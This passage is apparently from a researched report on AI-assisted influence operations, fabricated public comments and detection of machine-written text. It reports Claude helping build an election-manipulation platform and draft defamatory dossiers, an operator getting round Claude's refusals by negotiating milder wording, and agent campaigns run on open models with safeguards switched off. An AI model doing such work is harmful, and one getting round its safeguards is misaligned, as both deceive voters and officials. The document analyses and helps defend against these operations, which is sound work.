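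Persona text mattered less in the Malaysian case. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to an election-manipulation platform that included about 1,000 fake X accounts and a news site called Malaysia Pulse. The platform used census and electoral data to target voters in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies on the issues of race, religion and royalty. Claude helped build the software, rewrote real news for publication under invented names, and drafted dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

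The fake accounts mainly inflated views and likes, which requires no writing. One request was for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. The operator's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify the numbers and found no evidence that the content had spread among real users.

Claude refused some of the operator's requests, fully or in part. It recognised one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to wording that openly described a psychological operation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and continued building the same system. Anthropic does not estimate how much the refusals delayed the work.

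A smaller operation in Kenya is closer to plain astroturfing. One person had Claude write tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart. The person also used the same template to advertise shops. The operator had decided on the messages beforehand and needed the model only for volume and a natural tone. Anthropic found that the tweets did not reach any real people outside a network of fake accounts and local influencers.

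### Personas in the service of states

Three Iranian institutions used Claude to plan propaganda as well as write it. They were the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of the culture ministry; a propaganda office based in a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Claude produced manuals, campaign plans and persona systems, which are sets of invented speakers for delivering state messages. Someone working for the culture organisation wrote that its attachés abroad were "not to be the narrator, but the director".

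The Mashhad office ran a "content factory" where dozens of activists republished the security services' public statements through personas that had no visible link to those services. Other posts appeared to come from foreign writers, and some hashtag campaigns looked as though ordinary citizens had started them. The operators worked in six languages and planned to use 20.

The audience Anthropic observed was much narrower. Anthropic found the content on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app, in channels aligned with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Their followers probably agree with the messages already. The case therefore shows that a state institution can use a model to do the work of a planning office, but it provides little evidence that the invented speakers persuaded anyone abroad.

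Anthropic linked a similar network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The network promoted its leader's political programme through AI-generated avatars that looked like average Iranians. It also impersonated a real activist, using a model that had copied his writing style from about 8,400 of his posts. The network used the fake account to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise the account was AI-assisted. It then used archived messages from these conversations to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The profiles could endanger these people even if no one else ever saw the messages, so the campaign's reach is a poor measure of its harm.

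Another operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, aimed at an equally small audience. Its operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony about Sudan for two named people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council as if they were independent local witnesses. Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

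### Borrowed worries about energy and the environment

A persona can also express a worry that real people already have. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans from various backgrounds and generated short comments and images that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The posts appeared on X with links to real news stories about capacity auctions, which set what a grid operator pays power suppliers to be available when demand peaks.

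The same operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about failures of American policy. OpenAI considers this a new tactic. The operators need to reach only the influencer, who already has an audience.

Energy costs and pollution suit covert campaigns because the complaints can be true. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and a real household may well be paying more because of them. The fake personas mislead readers about who is complaining and how many people are. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes an earlier Chinese network that posted about Vietnam's alleged environmental damage in the South China Sea. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, fake accounts attacked the mining company Lynas over its plan for a rare earths plant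 in Texas, so the tactic does not depend on language models.

OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centres and because a related network spread false claims that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Companies that build data centres would benefit if people came to see local opposition to them as Chinese propaganda, but OpenAI's findings don't support that view. Most of the posts got little or no response, and the company acknowledges that the operators were exploiting concerns the public already had.

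### Invented experts and journalists

Fake ordinary people have to find their own readers. An invented expert or journalist can sometimes use an audience that someone else has built.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel with an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Users in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's website. Some of these posts came from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people but did little except share the institute's articles. In a sample of 36 articles on the website attributed to its experts, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

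Most of the social media posts got few views. The operation's Telegram channels posed as independent outlets in several countries and did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Follower counts can include fake accounts and people who never read the posts, so the real audience may have been smaller.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two more operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. They were the first it had rated as high-impact, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). In the Iranian operation, which OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines", the operators used the names of seven invented journalists to offer editors articles on the war between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and help with the pitches. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that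 most of the invented journalists had American biographies and all had matching social media accounts.

About a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of the articles. One had almost 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). One of the names had already become public in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign on its platforms, but the operation was still publishing in October.

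NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that one of the outlets, Daily Kos, had carried articles by invented authors in a community section where anyone can post without review. The Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and has since removed their pages. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

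The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian, which got few views, likes or replies. The people, the model and the subject were the same, but the route to readers differed. A long article also differs from a comment in other ways, so this comparison isn't an experiment. Still, it supports Nimmo's point about OpenAI's first cases, reported by Michigan Public (2024), that a model can produce content but doesn't help an operation put it in front of people credibly.

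The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", took its name from Mia Clark, the invented head of a think tank called the Social Research Center. Most of the think tank's original research was produced by people it hired in Latin America, who apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. They also used it to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings, including one that led the Bolivian government to deny that it was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz.

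The operation reached furthest through a different deception. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. Because of that response, OpenAI considers this the furthest-reaching operation it has found. The episode provides little evidence about persona text, since the school deception depended on a false official identity and real events. The operators also took credit for some events they had not caused, so their reports to superiors are unreliable unless other sources confirm them.

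### How far the operations spread

The table shows how the two companies rated the operations they disclosed between June and October 2026. It omits a set of Russian state-media accounts that Anthropic did not rate.

| Category | Operation | Furthest spread observed | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Kenyan tweets on electricity prices | Own accounts and local influencers | Anthropic |
| One | Chinese comments on data centres and tariffs | X, with little or no response | OpenAI |
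| Two | French network of news sites | Own sites and accounts | Anthropic |
| Two | Malaysian election platform | Own accounts on several platforms | Anthropic |
| Two | Iranian opposition network | Own media and accounts | Anthropic |
| Three | Iranian state institutions | Sympathetic channels | Anthropic |
| Three | Emirati campaign on Sudan | Several platforms | Anthropic |
| Three | Fake news videos in Bangladesh | Several channels and platforms | Anthropic |
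| Three (low end) | International Burke Institute | Telegram channels with up to 20,000 followers | OpenAI |
| Four | Iranian fake journalists | About a dozen online outlets | OpenAI |
| Four | Russian-run content in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts and local news | Anthropic |
| Five | Russian think tank in Latin America | Response from a European politician | OpenAI |

The operations that relied on fake ordinary people are mostly near the top of the table, and those that got into established media are at the bottom. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own cases, where state radio and television brought the widest genuine audiences. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for a radio station that presented it as the work of local journalists. The station already had listeners, so the persona only had to hide the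 material's source.

The middle of the scale is less reliable, because the companies seem to apply it differently. OpenAI gave the Burke Institute a Three because it saw some signs that real people had picked up the content. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos. The Malaysian platform also posted in several places, but got a Two. Even a One can involve judgement, because OpenAI describes the Chinese operators' comments as appearing on several platforms, but its rating refers to activity on only one.

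Views give a more concrete idea of the scale. In 2025, Iranian accounts that posed as Latinos typically got 150 to 350 views per post and no likes, OpenAI found. The average change in a population's opinion is roughly

share of people reached × average effect on each of them.

Suppose an operation publishes 1,000 posts that are each viewed 250 times, with every view from a different American adult. The posts reach 250,000 of about 265 million people, or roughly 0.1 per cent. If each post moves its readers by 3 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as AI-written policy messages did in Bai and colleagues' survey experiments, average opinion among all American adults shifts by 0.003 points. The real shift would be smaller, since many views of such posts probably come from other fake accounts.

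A local campaign could have a much larger effect on opinion with fewer readers. If forty posts about the gas appliance rule reach 5,000 of a town's 20,000 adults and shift those readers' opinions by 3 points on average, the town's average opinion shifts by 0.75 points. If the operation stayed on the town's forum, it would still be in Category One.

### Campaigns run by agents

In most of these cases, people ran the campaign and a model did the writing or programming. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), describes campaigns that needed far less human work. Groups in Iran, China and Israel used AI agents, which are programs that use a model to operate software and carry out tasks on their own. US officials and security researchers told the reporters that hundreds of agents had opened fake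 accounts, posted false content about politics and coordinated their messages.

The agents ran on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing such work. The reporters describe the campaigns as crude. The officials' account is hard to check because they were not authorised to speak publicly.

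According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, the Tel Aviv firm IntelEye used agents based on the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 working accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, responded that this was defensive research into how people could misuse such models, and that the agents' comments had not been very successful at increasing engagement. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, though an operation meant to inflame an argument might do the same. If it was a test, IntelEye ran it among real users who had not agreed to it, as the Zurich team did in its Reddit experiment.

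Schroeder and colleagues argue in *Science* (2026) that coordinated swarms of AI agents could become a serious threat to democracy. Each agent can keep a stable identity and remember its earlier conversations, while the swarm pursues one goal and adapts to how people respond. Readers see what look like many independent people who agree. Since people partly judge what is normal or true by how many others seem to believe it, a swarm could create a false consensus even if none of its posts was persuasive alone.

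The reach recorded so far does not suggest that this is already happening on a large scale. The agent campaigns in the Times investigation were crude, and most networks of fake commenters attracted few real readers. A swarm also needs varied voices, which post-trained models are poor at producing.

But the Breakout Scale is badly suited to testing the argument. It rates content higher when it spreads beyond the community where it started, whereas a swarm could do its damage by dominating a single forum. The randomised experiments don't settle the matter either, because most showed people a single message or conversation. Researchers could test the argument better by asking members of a community what they think other members believe, before and after they see a varying number of artificial personas. They could do this with volunteers on a purpose-built forum.

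DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether those campaigns influence public opinion is still in question. The case reports support the first claim well. One agency published thousands of articles in about 20 languages, and Iranian writers got published in English-language outlets. The evidence on persuasion is mostly view counts and a few public reactions.

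### Operations that nobody reports

Known operations have had low reach, but unknown ones may have done better. Suppose that 80 of 100 operations are careless and reach almost nobody, while 20 are careful and reach a large audience. If investigators catch and report 40 of the careless operations and one of the careful ones, readers would conclude that about 2 per cent of operations succeed, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

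The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because an operation that reaches many people attracts attention. For example, a tip from an outside research group led Anthropic to the Russian operator in the Central African Republic. Companies also stop some operations before they can build an audience, which lowers the ratings without showing what those operations would have achieved. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens after content goes live, and that it relies on public sources and other companies for that information.

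Misuse of open models is harder to detect and stop, because when someone runs a model on their own computer, its developer cannot see the prompts and has no account to ban. OpenAI has reported that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese open models that operators run locally, and it could not determine why the two Chinese groups in its June report used ChatGPT instead. The published cases may therefore overrepresent people who chose a monitored service despite the risk. US officials and security researchers revealed the agent campaigns, but they may notice only the largest or clumsiest ones.

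Even a complete list of operations would not show their effect on opinion, because there is no control group. A politician's response proves that a story reached the politician, but voters who saw it may have ignored it or already agreed with it. Bail and colleagues could at least use surveys from before and after to compare the attitudes of Twitter users who had and had not interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts. A similar study of the 2026 operations would require platforms to identify who saw the posts and researchers to have surveyed some of those people beforehand.

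## Case reports: fabricated opinion in public consultations and published polls

A campaign that wants to stop a regulation can convince the officials in charge that the public already opposes it, instead of persuading the public itself. The best-documented recent attempt concerns a rule on gas appliances, the same subject as the propane paragraph.

### The Southern California gas appliance rules

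The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules on new furnaces and water heaters, because gas models emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules set sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30 per cent of heaters in 2027 to 90 per cent in 2036. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. People could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

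The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract a handful of comments. On 6 June 2025 it rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that the emails had come through CiviClick, a company in Washington, DC, that called itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The report also appeared in GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

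Six months before that report, Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, had proudly described the campaign in a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said they had needed "real emails from real voters" quickly. Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. The campaign ran in two rounds because the district amended the rules halfway through.

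Twenty thousand emails from half a million people is a response rate of at most 4 per cent. That is plausible for people who have joined campaigns before and may only have to press a button, so the volume alone is not evidence of fraud.

### Who wrote the emails

After the first reports, Clevinger told both the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. According to Futurism, the company advertises an "AI powered automatic message generator" with "auto-randomizing" text. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger had credited the victory partly to personalised messages and "individual storytelling at a uniquely granular level". Supporters could have written those stories themselves, so the remark is consistent with the denial, but it doesn't establish who wrote them. Dylan Plummer of the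 Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that the denial was hard to believe. Nobody outside the campaign has shown which emails, if any, a model wrote.

The district's staff wrote to 172 of the people named on the emails to check whether they had agreed to send them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Staff also found several messages from a single CiviClick address that appeared to come from different people, and an email thanking the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that the district itself had written. A platform might send genuine messages through a shared address, but the mistake in the email to Nastri suggests that nobody had read it carefully.

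Three denials out of five replies are very weak evidence about the other emails. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of people who would deny writing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They were probably not a random sample, because someone alarmed by a letter in their name has more reason to reply than someone who sent it. Someone who pressed a button on an advertisement months earlier may also not recognise the resulting email. The number of false emails could range from 3 of the 172, if everyone who stayed silent had agreed to write, to 170, if none of them had.

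The district would have learned more by telephoning or visiting a random sample of 200 people, and trying each of them repeatedly, than by sending more emails. To estimate the share of denials to within 5 percentage points by email, it would have needed about 380 replies, which would have meant contacting about 13,000 people at the response rate it got. It still would not have heard from anyone who ignores such messages.

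Organisations that had supported the rules instead put the names in a searchable online database, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* Residents can look themselves up and report a comment they did not send. This could find many more victims, but it cannot be used to estimate the proportion of false comments, because people who did write have no reason to get in touch. The site attributes most of its comments to bulk submissions by political firms, and names Swing Strategies as well as CiviClick.

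People who retell the story tend to leave out these uncertainties. In June 2026 a coalition of Californian cities and counties wrote to legislators that a consultant had "used AI tools to generate twenty thousand emails" and that "many" people had denied knowledge of them. The letter appears in *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation. Three people had denied knowledge of the emails, and Clevinger had already denied using AI.

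### Whether the emails decided the vote

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said they had won by one vote, but both had a service to sell. In fact, one changed vote would have produced a tie, and the rules would have needed two changed votes for a majority.

There is some evidence from the meeting. Evan George of the University of California, Los Angeles, who watched it online, writes in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, who voted no, described constituents as "ready to run him out of town". But board members also heard from citizens in other ways. About 250 people joined the meeting to give their views, and George thought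 all the speakers were real. Many opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and wiring and the strain on the power grid.

The board had reasons besides the emails to vote no. Klink pointed out that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors to oppose them and had spread misleading information. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, threatened to go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. With so many pressures on twelve voters, nobody can work out how much the emails affected the result, and even the board members may not know.

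### Calls for an investigation

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. In March, 22 state and local elected officials made the same request to Bonta and four district attorneys, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). When Takemura checked in mid-March, no formal investigation had begun. An investigator with legal powers could demand CiviClick's records of who had agreed to what, and those records would answer most of the open questions.

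The case helped produce a law, SB 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. It forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person contacted a government agency, but lets people use AI for their own comments (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, the prohibition would not have applied to its emails, even if none of the senders had known about them.

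### The Bay Area, North Carolina and Ohio

In a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, a group organised by the Bay Area Council, a business association, used a platform called Speak4 to send air regulators emails opposing the region's pollution rules. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent, according to *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica. One of the ten people, Anthony Clewis, said: "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

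*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the known number of letters from the software company had grown to at least 85 by October. In the spring, the air district's staff had recommended a one-year delay to a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the council was campaigning against the rule. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Some of the letters date from 2025, so the payment's timing is not good evidence that Chevron paid for them.

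In North Carolina, CiviClick sent emails in support of a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to people they took to be constituents, but those people had not sent the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. Officials in Ohio and elsewhere have received apparently fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). All these campaigns favoured fossil fuels, but much of the reporting comes from environmental groups and news sites, which have less reason to look for forged letters that support their own side.

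### Four kinds of comment

People often call all such comments "AI-generated" or "fake", although there are four different kinds. A telephone call to the supposed sender would have a different result for each kind.

| Kind | What is real | What is false | Result of a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted letter from a willing person | The person and the opinion | Nothing, or some details | The person confirms it |
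| Letter in a real person's name without consent | The person | The consent, and perhaps the opinion | The person denies it |
| Letter from an invented person | Nothing | The person and the opinion | There is nobody to call |
| Inflated count | The comments actually sent | The total | There is no letter to ask about |

A British service called Objector belongs in the first row. It scans planning applications for grounds for objection and writes letters for people who oppose a project near their homes. Two Kent residents designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours on the planning process themselves. Officials may dislike the extra work, but the letters express the objections of real people. The California committee's analysis adds that such tools can help people with disabilities take part.

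A letter can mislead officials even when its sender agreed to send it. Suppose a woman outside town opposes the appliance rule and agrees to send a letter, and the software adds four power cuts and a winter of frozen pipes that she never had. If an official called, she would confirm that the letter was hers. The official would be right to count her as an opponent, but would be misled if they used the letter as evidence of how the rule affects rural homes.

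Sending letters in people's names without their consent doesn't require a language model. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on internet regulation in 2017, largely because of a bot scheme. The people whose names are misused are victims too, and unlike invented people, they can complain. The South Coast check could therefore uncover misused names but not invented people, who can't reply. Weiss's Medicaid test showed that invented commenters can get past an agency, but the five replies in California don't show whether CiviClick's emails included any.

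Inflating a comment count is even simpler. Until September 2026, the comment form on regulations.gov, the US government's main site for comments on federal rules, asked anyone who attached a file how many people it represented. The site added the number they entered, up to 999,999, to the displayed total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a public lands proposal, where the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules as a sign of public interest, but the site had posted 164,654.

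The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September but did not correct the old totals. A maintenance order for one type of Airbus aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. Some agencies post one copy of a mass letter to represent thousands, so a gap like this does not prove that the total was inflated. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, Marcum and Haddad found that most totals were close to the number posted, so the loophole seems to have distorted only a few.

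### Why numbers matter more in practice than in law

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, does not require them to consider how many comments they receive, according to Marcum and Paine, who have both read and answered such comments as federal officials. Agencies should instead weigh the substance of each distinct argument. One engineer who shows that a cost estimate is wrong should have more influence than 20,000 people who write that the rule is too expensive.

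Unlike a federal agency, the South Coast board includes county supervisors and city politicians who have to think about re-election. For them, a crowd of angry residents matters even if it has nothing new to say. Small governments may also lack the time to do more than count the comments. In a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, asked colleagues to imagine a city of fewer than 10,000 people that receives 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting.

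Marcum and Paine also found that federal rules attracted about 46,000 published comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, mostly because a few rules draw huge organised responses. Journalists report the totals, so officials may see them in the news.

But a count of comments would be a poor measure of public opinion even if every one were genuine. Twenty thousand people are about 0.1 per cent of the South Coast district's population, and a campaign chose which people to contact, so their comments reveal almost nothing about the views of the other 99.9 per cent. People who attend meetings are unrepresentative in a different way. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, cites a study of 115 Californian cities in which speakers at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than other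 residents.

Politicians can also misread a crowd when no software is involved. *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), a press release from an Orange County supervisor's office, credited the defeat of the appliance rules to more than 250 people who "spoke out against" them. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 250 people came to give their views, including supporters of the rules.

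Plummer told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments agencies receive, "the less credible all comments in general will become". In Southern California, this harms the rules' real opponents, including the two people who confirmed their emails, because the rules' supporters can now dismiss all 20,000 comments.

### Polls in which nobody was asked

An official who no longer trusts the comments submitted to a public consultation might commission a poll instead. The cheapest kind is a silicon sample, in which a language model answers as simulated respondents. Its accuracy varies widely from question to question, and some people object to calling it a poll even when its results are accurate.

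Publishing simulated results is not deceptive in itself. Verasight presented its forecasts for the 2026 Senate races as synthetic and put the word "polls" in quotation marks in its title. Pew published the answers of its digital twins beside those of real people. But the label can be dropped when others repeat the results. Reporters repeated the figure of 500,000 comments without finding out how the website had arrived at it. A headline such as "60 per cent of residents oppose gas appliance rule" could spread just as easily if the press release mentioned the simulation only in a footnote.

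Even if that headline happened to be right, and a survey of every resident would also have found 60 per cent opposed, readers would be wrong about where the number came from. They would believe that residents had given their views, when a model had predicted them. A weather forecast of 20 degrees is not a temperature reading, even on a day when it reaches 20 degrees. The difference matters most when the prediction is wrong, because only asking residents can reveal the error.

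One reply is that all polls rest on models. Few people agree to be interviewed, so a pollster has to assume that, after weighting, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Election pollsters also have to predict who will vote. For small groups, some pollsters go further and combine the answers they have with a statistical prediction:

estimate = *λ* × average answer + (1 − *λ*) × prediction.

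The weight *λ* depends on how many people in the group answered and how good the prediction is. If the group divides about evenly on a yes-or-no question and such predictions typically miss by 8 points, the best weight for *n* random interviews is

*λ* = *n*/(*n* + 39),

where 39 is the sampling variance of a single answer, 2,500, divided by 8². With 400 interviews, the answers determine 91 per cent of the estimate. With 10, they determine only 20 per cent, and the prediction supplies the rest. A respectable poll's figure for rural voters over 65 may therefore be mostly a model's work, and its publisher should say so.

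In a silicon sample, no people answer the survey questions, so *n* is zero and real answers play no part in the result. If a long power cut reduced rural support for the appliance rule from 40 to 25 per cent, and rural residents were 30 per cent of the population, a good statewide poll would show a drop of about 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. The silicon sample would show no change unless someone added the power cut to the prompts and the model predicted its effect correctly. Even THESEUS used its human interviews to fill in the personas' traits, not to find out what people thought about the test questions.

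The reply is therefore a good argument against treating human polls as pure measurement, but it only weakly supports calling a simulation a poll. A simulation that had matched human surveys on similar questions for years would be useful evidence of what people think, and it might be all a campaign needs to decide where to send leaflets. But its users would have to keep surveying people to know whether it was still accurate.

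Another objection is that simulated answers create opinions where none exist, because many residents have never heard of the rule. People polled directly also often answer questions about things they have never considered, but they can say that the question makes no sense, or that their worry is the cost of rewiring the house, which nobody has asked about.

A public consultation exists partly to hear such things, and a simulation can supply only those the model already associates with people like them. A simulation also leaves officials with no way to check the responses. The South Coast staff could at least write to 172 people and ask whether they had sent the emails, but a synthetic poll would have had no respondents to contact.

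## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

Software that detects machine-written text would be much quicker than writing to 172 people, as the South Coast staff did. But most posts and comments are written by people, so even a small error rate would mean many of them are falsely accused of using a machine.

### Why a single post is hard to classify

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) describes two main kinds of detector. One measures how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose words they rate as likely. The other is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing. Both add up many weak clues, and a short post contains few of them.

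Suppose each token provides a little evidence, and that the average difference between machine and human text is 0.15 times the random variation from one token to the next. Over *n* tokens the difference grows in proportion to *n*, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √*n*. The two kinds of text are therefore

0.15 × √*n*

standard deviations apart. For an article of 600 tokens that is 3.7, and a detector set to make both kinds of error equally often would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time. For a post of 40 tokens it is 0.95, and the same detector would be wrong about 32 per cent of the time. Real tokens are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but short texts are harder for any method of this kind.

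Dawkins and colleagues generated 505,159 posts on 11 divisive topics, including climate change, abortion and Brexit, and compared them with real tweets from before March 2022, when few people could have used a model to write them. A classifier trained on text from the same models reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on short posts, so the clues in each token can be much stronger than in the example. Accuracy dropped significantly for models that the researchers had trained further, and much more when the detectors had no access to those models. Investigators usually lack that access because they rarely know which model a campaign used. People did no better in a test with 250 participants, who were right 54 per cent of the time about tweets from one of the modified models, when guessing would have been right half the time.

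SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) describes a similar result from a study in *PNAS*. The 1,122 participants compared real posts about the 2024 US presidential debate with AI-written ones, and correctly identified the AI-written post in 58.6 per cent of comparisons. They tended to think that negative posts came from people and positive ones from AI, which would make fake accounts that post angry AI-written messages harder to spot. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo objected that some of the supposedly human posts may also have been AI-written, because the researchers had used an unreliable tool to exclude automated accounts. If so, people may be somewhat better at recognising AI-written posts than the study suggests.

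An accurate detector would still have trouble with rare events. Imagine one that catches 95 per cent of synthetic posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. Among 10,000 posts, 2 per cent, or 200, are synthetic. The detector flags 190 of these and also 490 of the 9,800 human posts. The share of flagged posts that are really synthetic is

190/(190 + 490) = 28 per cent.

A platform that deleted every flagged post would remove more than two posts written by people for each synthetic one. If half of all posts were synthetic, about 95 per cent of the posts flagged by the same detector would be synthetic.

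The example's 2 per cent is close to a published estimate. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.4 per cent of texts and 12 per cent of images about the 2024 US election as AI-generated. Estimates this low are sensitive to false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human texts, false alarms would make up most of a 1.4 per cent total. The researchers also found that about 3 per cent of the accounts spreading AI text were responsible for 80 per cent of it, so investigators have reason to look at accounts instead of single posts.

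### Looking for campaigns instead of posts

Fifteen posts of 40 tokens contain as much text as one 600-token article, so an account gives a detector much more evidence than a single post does. Suppose a platform runs the detector from the example on 20 posts from each account and investigates only accounts with at least five flagged posts. If errors are independent, it will investigate about 0.26 per cent of human accounts and almost every fully synthetic account. If 2 per cent of accounts are synthetic, about 89 per cent of those it investigates will be synthetic.

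But errors are often not independent. Someone who writes very formally, or who uses a chatbot to correct their English, may set off a false alarm with every post. The calculation also assumes that each fake person posts repeatedly. If a campaign uses hundreds of accounts that post only once or twice, the investigator has to group posts by time or topic instead of by account.

*Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) found in tests that unreliable classifiers could still reveal a campaign, provided that it spread a large amount of artificial content at once. For example, suppose a topic attracts 1,000 human posts an hour and a weak detector wrongly flags about 100 of them, usually within 20 either way. If a campaign adds 100 synthetic posts in one hour and the detector catches 60, the total rises to about 160 flags, far more than chance would explain, although most of the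 flags are still wrong. An investigator can tell that something unusual happened in that hour without knowing which posts belong to the campaign.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) developed this into a method that groups posts by time, user and topic. Grimme used GPT to write messages, placed them among real social media posts and compared several detectors. The best was based on RoBERTa, an older language model often used for classifying text. After grouping, the method recovered clear patterns from the small planted campaigns. Applied to posts from the 2024 US presidential election, it found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and signs of coordination across users, periods and new topics.

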